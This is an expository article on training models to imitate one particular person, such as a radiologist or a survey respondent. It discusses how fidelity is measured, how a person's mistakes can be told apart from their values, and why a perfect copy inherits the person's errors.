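# Imitating individual people and copying their mistakes

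## What it means to imitate one particular person

In imitation learning, a machine learning model learns a task from records of people doing it. The records usually come from many people, and the developers want the model to learn the skill, no matter whose it is. Sometimes they instead want it to grade scans as a particular doctor does, play chess as a particular player does, or answer new survey questions as a particular respondent would. Such a model may learn the person's mistakes along with their knowledge, style and values. Whether it does depends on how it is trained, and copying the mistakes is desirable for some purposes but not others.

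Suppose a hospital trains a model on one radiologist's grades of pneumonia severity in chest X-rays. Most AI systems of this kind learn from a single expert's labels, according to van Assen, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2022) in *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*. They had six experienced radiologists grade 1,208 X-rays from COVID-19 patients as normal, mild, moderate or severe. All six agreed on only 18% of the X-rays. Two tended to grade higher than their colleagues, and two lower. One radiologist graded the whole set again four months later and gave the same grade 69% of the time. A model trained on one of the high graders could predict that radiologist's grades very accurately and still misjudge how severe a patient's pneumonia is. The hospital has to decide whether it wants the grade this radiologist would give or the grade the X-ray warrants.

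People can easily miss that there is a decision to make, because the training data look the same either way. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that much of ordinary machine learning is already imitation, although few people describe it that way. Object-recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, because the "right answer" in the training file is something a person wrote down.

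### The basic set-up

A demonstrator is a person whose recorded actions, answers or labels a model learns to imitate. The simplest way to learn from one is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation, with no other measure of success. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats this as ordinary classification, with situations as inputs and actions as labels, and gives a self-driving car as an early example.

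Let π(*a* | *s*, *i*) be the probability that person *i* takes action *a* in situation *s*. For the radiologist, *s* is a film, *a* is one of the four grades and *i* is the radiologist's identity. A demonstrator-conditioned model takes the person's identity as an input, so it can grade the same film "mild" for one radiologist and "moderate" for another. The training data must therefore record who did what, as in the set-up of *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022), where every recorded run of situations and actions carries the index of the person who produced it. Without the index, a model can learn only a blend of everyone's behaviour. If one radiologist always calls a certain kind of film mild, another always calls it moderate, and both graded equally many such films, the blended model gives each grade a probability of one half,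 which matches neither radiologist.

Training usually works by reducing cross-entropy. For each recorded example, the model outputs a probability for every possible action, and its penalty is −log π(*a* | *s*, *i*), where *a* is the action the person took. If the radiologist wrote "moderate", the penalty is 1.39 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.25, and 0.22 if it gave 0.8. The formula does not include the true condition of the patient's lungs. Minimizing the average penalty amounts to finding the model that makes the recorded behaviour most probable, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. If the radiologist calls a certain kind of film mild seven times in ten and moderate three times in ten, the average penalty is lowest when the model outputs exactly 0.7 and 0.3. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) states the general result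 that the learned distribution of behaviour converges on the demonstrator's own, provided that the family of models contains one that matches it.

Driving and chess add a complication because each action changes the situations that follow. A model can predict a driver's actions well on the roads the driver took, yet go badly wrong when its own small deviations lead to situations the driver never faced. This problem doesn't arise when grading films one at a time or answering separate survey questions.

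### Annotator models and digital twins

Two lines of research use this set-up under other names. One builds annotator models, which predict the label that a particular annotator would give to an item. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for such models. In one item, a man called Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated the sarcasm of that reply 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a six-point scale. One task asked competitors to predict each annotator's rating. Another asked only for the spread of ratings, which for this item is half ones, a quarter twos and a quarter threes.

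A digital twin is a language model given or trained on one real person's data so that it answers as that person would. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) say in *Synthetic Personalities* that a realistic twin should reproduce the person's opinions, specific knowledge and "characteristic gaps", which makes mistakes part of what the twin should copy. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) leave open in *Twin-2K-500* whether twins should be "improved" humans or should also replicate people's departures from good reasoning.

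### Telling the model which person

Developers can supply *i* in several ways. The simplest is an identity code, an arbitrary label such as "doctor 17". Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained a network on retinal photographs graded by 31 doctors. The network had a separate final layer for each doctor and shared everything else. A doctor's grade on an image adjusted only the shared part and that doctor's final layer. The code selects which final layer to read.

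A learned vector replaces the arbitrary label with a short list of numbers, which training adjusts to help predict what the person does. People who behave alike can then end up with similar vectors. What a vector can represent depends on the model that uses it. Beliaev and colleagues combine a person's vector with a description of the situation to get a level of expertise between 0 and 1. A person at 1 acts as the best policy would, and in tasks with a fixed set of actions, a person at 0 picks one at random. This model can represent someone who is good at chess openings and erratic in endgames, but not someone who plays the same wrong move every time.

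A developer using a large language model can put the person's past answers in the prompt. Toubia and colleagues turn a participant's earlier survey into text, with every question, option and answer, and the model then answers new questions in that person's place. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that this record is about 128,000 characters long for the same participants. One team in the annotator competition used only ten of an annotator's past labels. A prompt works immediately for a new person, while an identity code requires first training the model on that person's data.

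Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, in the purest case only on one person's record. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used a mixed form in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They fine-tuned a model on some participants' interviews and answers, then tested it on other participants, giving it their interviews and surveys as input.

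Age, sex, education and political party specify a person much less precisely. Two people with the same profile get the same predictions, so the predictions miss whatever is peculiar to either person, including their errors.

### Fidelity and correctness

Fidelity is how closely a model's outputs match what the person it imitates does. Correctness is how well an output meets a standard that does not depend on what that person does.

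A model can often give the same answers as a person without imitating that person. Suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a film shows a fracture, and is right on 90% of films. A perfect copy of the radiologist is also right on 90%. A model that reads every film correctly, and has never seen this radiologist's work, matches the radiologist's answers on 90% of films, so a 90% match is weak evidence of copying. The two models differ only on the 10% of films that the radiologist got wrong, where only the copy repeats the errors.

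Measuring correctness requires a standard, and in medicine that standard is often the judgement of other doctors. Guan and colleagues used a committee of three retinal specialists who discussed disputed images until they agreed. Van Assen and colleagues compared each radiologist with the other five, which at least keeps the person being tested out of the reference. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two radiologists label 650 X-rays from the image alone and, separately, label the written reports on the same patients without seeing the images. Switching from one set of labels to the other changed which models scored best. Neither set is simply the truth, because whoever wrote a report usually knows the patient's history, and an annotator with only the image does not. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*,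 adds that many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion between careful practitioners, so calling something a mistake is itself a judgement. For many survey questions, such as how much someone likes their job, no outside standard exists, so researchers can measure only fidelity.

### How researchers measure fidelity

The most direct measure is the matching rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer equals the person's. It works well when the answers are categories. On a numerical scale, a close answer deserves some credit, so researchers divide the distance between the two answers by the scale's range and subtract the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. These scores can make an imitation seem better than it is, since uniformly random answers scored 0.629 in the studies by Peng and colleagues.

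Correlation across people measures whether, on a given question, the model gives higher answers for the people who actually answered higher. An invented example shows how much this can differ from accuracy. Four radiologists estimate what percentage of the lung is affected in one film, and two models try to predict each radiologist's estimate.

| Radiologist | Own estimate | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
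| A | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 25 |
| D | 40 | 60 | 25 |
| Average distance from the person | – | 20 | 10 |
| Correlation with the people | – | 1.0 | none |

Model 1 puts the four radiologists in the correct order but gets every answer wrong. Model 2 does not distinguish between them, but its answers are closer to theirs on average. If a CT scan later put the true figure at 30%, Model 1's output for radiologist A would match that figure exactly but still be 20 points away from A's own answer. Real data can show a similar gap between correlation and accuracy. On one question in the study by Peng and colleagues, about feeling a lack of control, giving the model a person's full record instead of only demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

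Published figures also do not always use the same kind of correlation. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates the correlation across people on one item from the correlation across items within one person. A high correlation of the second kind is much easier to achieve. Most people agree more strongly with "I love my family" than with "I enjoy being ill", so a model that reproduces only this general pattern will correlate with almost anybody's answers, even with no information about that person.

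The remaining family of measures compares whole distributions. Manhattan distance adds up the differences in probability, answer by answer. Earth mover's distance also counts how far the probability has to move along the scale, so predicting "severe" for a "mild" case counts as twice the error of predicting "moderate". Over a group, these measures can miss individual errors completely. If a model swaps two people's answers, the group's distribution is perfect but both predictions are wrong. For a single person whose answers vary, these measures can favor a different model than the matching rate does. For the films that the radiologist calls mild 70% of the time and moderate 30%, a model that always outputs "mild" matches a given reading 70% of the time. A model that outputs the two grades at random in the radiologist's proportions matches only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), although its distribution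 is exactly right.

In Guan and colleagues' data, two readings of the same image by the same doctor agreed 70.7% of the time. It would be odd to expect a copy to match a person more often than the person matches their own earlier answers. Researchers therefore measure test-retest consistency, meaning how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later, and divide the model's score by it. Park and colleagues retested their participants after two weeks, reasoning that answers shift with measurement error, uncertainty and real changes of mind. In Toubia and colleagues' survey, participants scored 81.72% against their own earlier answers and their digital twins scored 71.72%, a ratio of about 88%.

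These ratios are easy to misread. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the widely quoted figure of 85% for twins built from interviews is one of these ratios, not a raw rate of agreement. The ratios can also exceed 100%. The radiologist who alternates between mild and moderate would repeat a grade 58% of the time if each reading were independent, so the model that always outputs "mild", which matches 70% of the grades, would score 70/58, or 121%.

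A model can also achieve a low average error by knowing people in general, as *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns after finding that many of its models stayed close to typical answers. The remedy is to report an uninformed guesser's score next to the model's. In Park and colleagues' data, giving everyone the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and the participants' own consistency was 79.5%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised score of 75% for a method that ignores the individual. Random guessing on Toubia and colleagues' questions scored 59.17%, or 72% after dividing by consistency. The twins with the 88% ratio had therefore covered a little over half the distance between guessing and the person's own consistency.

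## What counts as a person's mistake

Suppose a radiologist writes "mild" on a pneumonia film that colleagues would grade "moderate". The radiologist may have made a typing error, may have learned the wrong cut-off in training and grade every such film too low, or may be right while the colleagues are wrong. The training file contains the word "mild" in all three cases. A developer who wants a faithful copy of the radiologist can ignore the difference, but one who wants the radiologist's knowledge without the errors must first decide which grades are errors.

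### Kinds of mistake

A random error is a mistake the person would probably not repeat if given the same case again. For example, a radiologist might recognise moderate pneumonia but click "mild" because the two buttons are side by side. The radiologist who graded the COVID-19 films twice changed about three grades in ten. If each film has one correct grade, at least one of the two grades was wrong whenever they differed, though some of these errors may not have been slips.

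A systematic error is a mistake the person makes reliably in a given kind of case. Biases are a familiar source. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) give the example of the gambler's fallacy in radiology, where a radiologist who has seen several healthy films in a row starts to feel that a diseased one is due. The next patient's lungs are unrelated to the previous patients', so the feeling can only distort the reading.

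False beliefs lead people to do things that would be sensible if those beliefs were true. In an example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), someone walks to a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. The walk is wasted, but nothing is wrong with the person's taste in food or choice of route.

Sometimes a person has the right aim and all the facts, but still cannot work out what to do. In some energy markets, suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that customers, who presumably want to pay less, often miss the cheapest supplier when the tariffs are complicated. This is a limit of skill, which a clearer leaflet or a calculator might remove.

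Neither would help a person who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. This smoker knows the facts and reasons correctly about them, but acts against the conclusion. Philosophers call this weakness of will. Evans and colleagues warn that a model could predict such a person's behaviour very well and still misidentify what the person values.

Finally, some answers look like errors only because the person has unusual values or information. Suppose one doctor considers a missed pneumonia nine times as bad as a false alarm. That doctor should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above 10%, because at exactly 10% the expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). A colleague who considers the two outcomes equally bad should diagnose it only above 50%. The two doctors will disagree about an X-ray with a 30% probability of pneumonia, but neither has made a mistake. The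 first doctor will still be wrong about 70% of such X-rays, and anyone who only counts false alarms will conclude that this doctor is bad at the job.

A decision can also look like a mistake when the person knew something that the data doesn't record. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, considers judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. A judge may depart from a statistical model's recommendation because of something they noticed in the courtroom that isn't in the file.

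### Four tests, and a case where each misleads

One way to look for a mistake is to give the person the same case again and see whether the answer changes. This test misses errors that a person makes consistently, so baseball umpires could do well on it while making many wrong calls. The rulebook defines the strike zone, the area a pitch must cross to count as a strike, as a rectangle, but umpires call a shorter, wider oval in data that Kleinberg and colleagues reproduce.

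A changed answer does not prove that a person made a mistake. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch. It seems odd for the time of the choice to matter so much, but we can't tell from this whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

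Another test is whether the person would withdraw the answer on reflection. The statistician Leonard Savage did so in a famous case, the Allais paradox, which Infante and colleagues retell. Savage considered two choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He preferred the certain money.
- An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the larger prize.

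Together these preferences broke the axioms of Savage's own theory of rational choice. To see why, he imagined a lottery with 100 tickets. On tickets 12 to 100, both options in the first choice pay $500,000 and both options in the second pay nothing, so those tickets give no reason to prefer either option. On tickets 1 to 11, both choices are between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage found that he would take the certain money, so he reversed his second preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

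He could have restored consistency equally well by reversing the first preference. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a study of the same puzzle by Slovic and Tversky, in which participants disagreed about which answer was rational. When the experimenters argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. A person may therefore withdraw a good answer because somebody argued well against it. People are also partly blind to their own biases, so they may sincerely defend a bad answer.

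In medicine, the usual test for a mistake is whether other experts reject the answer. This fails when the other experts share an error. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research by Pierson and colleagues showing that clinicians are more likely to overlook physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. A panel of typical clinicians would outvote a lone doctor who noticed these problems, and a developer who trusted the panel would delete the only correct labels. The verdict can also depend on who is asked. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

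In medicine, an outside standard for what counts as a mistake is often another doctor's opinion. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a biopsy result is often the judgement of the pathologist who read the sample. If a radiologist's reading disagrees with the biopsy result, either the radiologist or the pathologist could be wrong.

Even an indisputable fact can mislead if it only became known after the decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. She must either call (match Bob's bet and compare cards) or fold (give up the hand). Bob could be holding any of 990 pairs of cards, and only one of them, the two remaining tens, beats her. If he does hold those tens, Alice loses money by calling, but calling was still the right decision given the odds.

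### The inversion problem

A developer usually cannot run any of these tests, because the training data contain only what people did. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem. The developer wants to know about a mental state, such as a preference or a considered judgement, but has to infer it from behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine commander cannot see the surrounding ocean, and has only the time that each sound pulse takes to return. The commander can use physics to infer the surroundings from these times, because the speed of sound in water depends on known factors such as temperature and salinity. A developer needs a similar theory from psychology to infer mental states from behaviour.

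Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reorders food. The owner cannot resist Doritos tortilla chips and compromises by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry's data show that Doritos run out as soon as they arrive, so it starts to order large bags, then more large bags, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. The pantry predicts very well what the owner will eat. More data would improve its predictions without bringing them any closer to what the owner would choose on a calm day.

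The other example is the automated radiologist, which developers train to predict what a radiologist will say about an X-ray, although they want the radiologist's expert judgement of it. The two can differ because radiologists get tired. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. They know of no system for automating medical judgements that accounts for this, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. Radiologists can also miss things through inattention. In one experiment, researchers superimposed a picture of a gorilla on the last of a series of images, and a large share of the radiologists did not see it, which presumably didn't reflect their considered judgement of the image.

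The evidence that this matters in practice is better for recommendations than for expert judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of two Facebook algorithms. Newsfeed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, systematically ranked posts by friends of the other group lower for both white and Black Americans. This was true even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the posts. When asked directly, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The researchers did not find the same pattern in People You May Know, the algorithm that suggests new friends. The proposed explanation is that people scroll through posts almost automatically but choose friends with some thought, so Newsfeed learned from their reflexes. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no equally direct evidence of harm from automated experts.

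Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues describe the same gap in *Human bias in algorithm design* as one between "wants" and "shoulds". Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream something lowbrow. A viewer who is tired after work may be right to watch a comedy, in which case the list records only what they wish they were the sort of person to watch, rather than their true preference.

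### Why the same behaviour fits many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this ambiguity would remain even if the observer knew the person's complete policy, meaning the action the person takes in every possible situation. Watching the person for longer would therefore not resolve it.

The observer's task is to split this policy π into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner is the procedure that turns wants into actions, and it includes all of the person's intelligence, biases and lapses. A pair fits the behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, or *p*(*R*) = π. Given the correct pair, the person's mistakes are the actions that serve *R* less well than some other available action would.

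A person's behaviour alone can't rule out any goal, because every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that reproduces everything the person does. For example, the goal could be to lose at every game, and the planner could ignore that goal and always output the person's actual policy.

Scientists face a similar problem when they draw a curve through a set of points, because infinitely many curves fit them. They usually choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether the same preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, would work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

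A program that describes a fitting pair needs only a short addition to output the policy, because it can apply the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Yet three absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because each takes only a few lines to construct from the policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs the policy regardless.
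- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and the planner chooses the most wanted action.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do in each situation, and the planner chooses the least wanted action.

According to the first two pairs, the person never makes a mistake. According to the third, the person does nothing else.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Suppose a planner *p* and a reward function *R* sensibly describe somebody. We can make a second pair by reversing the sign of every number in *R* and using a planner that reverses the signs back before doing what *p* would do. This pair describes a person who wants the opposite of everything the first one wants, but whose planning is perverse in exactly the way that produces the same behavior. It takes only a few extra symbols to write down.

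Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the remaining step, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it. A sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete description would have to specify the size of each such effect. It would also have to settle questions people disagree about, such as the rational answer to Savage's gambles. The argument has a technical loophole because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. But that person would have to know the sensible pair already, and the argument assumes an ordinary language in which operations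 such as reversing a sign are short.

Alice's poker hand makes a small worked case. Her cards are excellent, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice might want to win money. Alternatively, she might be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. She might estimate her chances from the cards, which suggest that she is ahead, or from Bob's confidence, which suggests that she is behind. If she acts rationally on her estimate, the four combinations give these actions:

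| Alice's goal | She goes by the cards | She goes by Bob's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Win money | Calls | Folds |
| Let Bob win | Folds | Calls |

Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. An observer can conclude either that she wants money and is judging by the cards, or that she wants Bob to win and takes his confidence as a sign of a strong hand. If Bob turns over a weak hand, the call was a success on the first reading and a misjudgement on the second.

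Watching Alice in other games would help, especially games in which she knew Bob's cards. If she called only with the better hand in those games, most people would conclude that she wants money. That conclusion assumes she chooses sensibly when she has full information. Someone who wanted to lose and reliably chose the wrong action would play those games the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside the decision procedure might help. If Alice were a computer program, the code might show that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the estimate is above 50%. Another program might estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call when the estimate is below 50%. The two programs have different goals, and someone reading the code could tell them apart. But this still depends on the variables meaning what their names suggest, and the parts of a human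 brain aren't labelled.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. Their result does not show how much a researcher could infer after adding a few such assumptions.

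Evans and colleagues add assumptions about two failings, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. They model inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how impatient the person is. With *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, they are worth 110/32 = $3.44 and 100/31 = $3.23 today, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. On the thirtieth day, the person takes the $100 instead.

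They applied this to a person walking around a small map with several places to eat. In one scene the person takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If the model allows only for random noise, part of this route has to be an accident. If it includes hyperbolic discounting, we can infer that the person values the café more, since they set out for it, but not by much, since they gave in. If it also allows for false beliefs, other explanations are possible, such as that the person wanted doughnuts all along and didn't know that another branch was closer.

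In the most informative test, the person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and on the trip to the café took a long detour that avoided a doughnut shop. A model that allowed for inconsistency over time gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, while a model that didn't inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same scenes, 54% agreed with the first model, but this is weak support because the margin of error was 7 points, which includes an even split. The person was also imaginary and had no real preference to check, so the comparison measures agreement with human intuition. The experiment does show how much the assumptions matter, because the same three trips led to opposite conclusions about the person's preference depending on which failings the model allowed for.

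Similar methods can account for limited skill. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planning a little way ahead, acting, and then planning again. This makes it possible to infer a person's goal from a plan that failed. A method that assumed perfect planning might infer that a person who walked into a dead end had wanted to be there.

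For some decisions, a researcher can separate values from errors fairly precisely. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions in which the person trades one kind of mistake against another, like the two doctors with thresholds of 10% and 50%. If every film is obviously healthy or obviously diseased, the doctors make the same diagnoses, so nobody can tell their values apart. Ambiguous films reveal the difference because the doctors switch from "no" to "yes" at different probabilities. The paper proves that greater uncertainty makes the person's trade-off easier to identify, and that a researcher can identify it in some cases even when the person does not decide optimally.

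Rambachan carries out this kind of separation on real decisions by New York judges. He first proves a negative result similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's. Suppose every recorded fact about a defendant might affect how much a judge minds jailing that person. Then some combination of values and private information can explain any pattern of decisions, unless the data on missed court dates rule out useful private information. The same is true if the researcher knows nothing about what the jailed defendants would have done after release. So he assumes that only certain facts, such as race, can affect the judge's values, while others, such as a history of missed court dates, affect only the judge's estimate of risk. He also assumes that the courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so the defendants whom lenient judges release give some indication of how those jailed by stricter judges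 would have behaved.

Under these assumptions, some patterns of decisions can only be mistakes. Suppose a judge releases a group of defendants of whom 40% miss their court date, and jails others of the same race of whom at most 30% would have missed theirs. It would have been better to jail more of the first group and fewer of the second, however much the judge minds jailing people. Rambachan estimates that, under the same assumptions, at least 20% of New York City judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic mistakes of this kind. They reacted too little to the difference between defendants with predictably high and predictably low risk. But if judges have a principled reason to treat a history of missed court dates as more than evidence about risk, some of these apparent mistakes might reflect their values.

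Asking people what they want seems much simpler. The smoker will say they want to quit, and the pantry owner will say they want fewer Doritos. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small survey could correct a large system. If 50-year-old pantry owners regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, and 18-year-old athletes mostly do not, the developer can apply that difference to millions of people who never took the survey.

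But answering a survey is also behaviour, and people make mistakes when they do it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. Morewedge and colleagues add that people often cannot explain their preferences, because they know what they decided but not how, and conclude that stated preferences cannot fully replace observed behaviour. Believing the smoker's words over the smoker's actions assumes that what people say is more reliable than what they do, which is very plausible for smoking but much less so for the Netflix watch list.

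### What unlimited data would leave unsolved

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion to Armstrong and Mindermann by imagining a developer who has unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The developer's task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he argues that it is still very hard.

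Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. In this problem the predictions are already perfect, but they only allow the developer to imitate the person perfectly, including the mistakes. To do better than the person, the developer needs a model of the person's errors that specifies which parts of the behaviour to keep and discard. Predictive accuracy cannot identify the right error model, because two error models can predict the same behaviour and disagree about which parts of it are mistakes. Christiano suspects that writing down all the ways humans fall short of rationality would be no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

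He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and their aims are obvious. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company, where nobody can easily say what a perfect version of the person would do.

### Whether a rational self remains

The arguments so far have treated the person's real goals as hidden, but Infante and colleagues question whether such goals always exist. They criticize a practice called preference purification, in which some economists attribute people's inconsistent choices to mistakes and try to reconstruct what each person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an inner rational agent, a perfectly logical self with consistent preferences,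 trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

An experiment with coffee mugs shows why they find this doubtful. The researchers asked some students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave other students a mug and asked at what price they would sell it. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, so they faced the same options. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. People seem to feel losing a mug more strongly than gaining one. That hardly seems a good reason to double the price, but we still can't tell whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

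They develop the point with a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary man, chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. If Joe has a hidden true preference, SuperReasoner should act on it wherever the cake is. SuperReasoner knows precisely how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may still be unable to say which is better overall, because there may be no correct way to weigh pleasure against health. He still has Joe's inclination to take whichever is in front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. Removing every defect in Joe's thinking may therefore leave his choice just as dependent on which food is in front.

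Infante and colleagues also see no reason to expect that slow, deliberate thought could produce a complete and consistent set of preferences on its own. It evolved later than fast, automatic thought and on top of it, and much of its work seems to be helping when automatic thought runs into difficulty. This is a psychological objection to purification if its supporters identify the inner agent with deliberate thought and the shell with automatic reactions.

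Their objection applies to tastes and values, and to judgements such as how satisfied someone is with their life, where no ranking exists outside the person. They accept that a customer who pays more for identical electricity has probably made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price, independently of anyone's opinion. An error in reading an X-ray can often be identified independently of opinion too, since the patient either has pneumonia or does not.

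One reply is that a person's preferences can be corrected without assuming that the person contains a perfect reasoner. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which depends on how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which requires only that the person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together. On the structural view, purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of the person who is fully consistent and otherwise as similar to the real one as possible. If someone intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit over cake, and intends to choose the cake, changing that last intention makes the person consistent.

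This works well when one change is clearly smaller than the others, but with the mugs it is not clear which is smallest. A student who would pay $3.12 for a mug and would sell it for $7.12 could become consistent by raising the first figure, lowering the second or settling somewhere in between. Infante and colleagues would let an economist or a doctor who needs a single figure choose one for the purpose at hand, as long as nobody claims it is what the person really wanted. They call this regularisation. A developer who builds an error-free copy of the student has to choose a figure in the same way, so the copy's price for the mug will be partly the developer's choice.

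## Which mistakes a copy of one person keeps

Suppose somebody knows the correct answer to every case, but the developer trains the model only on one person's answers, with no sign of which are wrong. Under certain conditions, the model ends up exactly as fallible as the person. Developers often break those conditions unintentionally, and the model then loses some of the person's mistakes and keeps others.

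### Why a perfect copy is only as good as the person

The argument has three premises:

- Training succeeds completely, so for every case the model gives each answer the same probability as the person does.
- The model answers by drawing at random from those probabilities. Such a model is a sampling copy, because it outputs each answer as often as the person would give it.
- The model and the person face the same cases with the same information, and the same standard of correctness applies to both.

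A copy that gives each answer as often as the person does also makes each mistake as often. If a radiologist calls a certain kind of abnormal scan normal one time in ten, the copy does too, so on average it scores the same as the radiologist.

To derive this, let *r*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if answer *a* is correct in case *s*, and 0 if it is wrong. Anyone who answers with probabilities π(*a* | *s*) has the average score

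*V*(π) = E[ Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) *r*(*s*, *a*) ],

where E is the average over cases. Under the first premise, the model's probabilities π̂ equal the person's, which is where cross-entropy training ends with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Substituting π̂ for π gives *V*(π̂) = *V*(π). Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a more general result, that a sampling copy of several experts who contribute equally never scores higher on average than the best of them.

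Real training only gets close to the person's probabilities. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on how far this can lower the copy's score below the person's. Suppose the developer has a list of *N* candidate patterns of behaviour, one of which is the person's, and picks the one that makes *m* recorded answers most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy then scores at most √(6 ln(2*N*/δ)/*m*) below the person. For a million candidates, 10,000 answers and 95% confidence, that is about 10 percentage points. If the person never makes mistakes, the square root disappears and the limit falls to about 1 point. The proof works by limiting the distance between the two sets of probabilities, which also limits how far the copy can score above the person.

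A copy can therefore have a different error rate from the person only if at least one premise is false. A most-likely-answer copy always outputs the answer the person would give most often, instead of sampling. A formula too simple to express everything the person does cannot match their probabilities, however much data there is. Copiers may also be more or less able than the person in other ways. A model that lacks some of the person's information is not given the same cases. A model trained on many people learns a blend of their probabilities instead of one person's.

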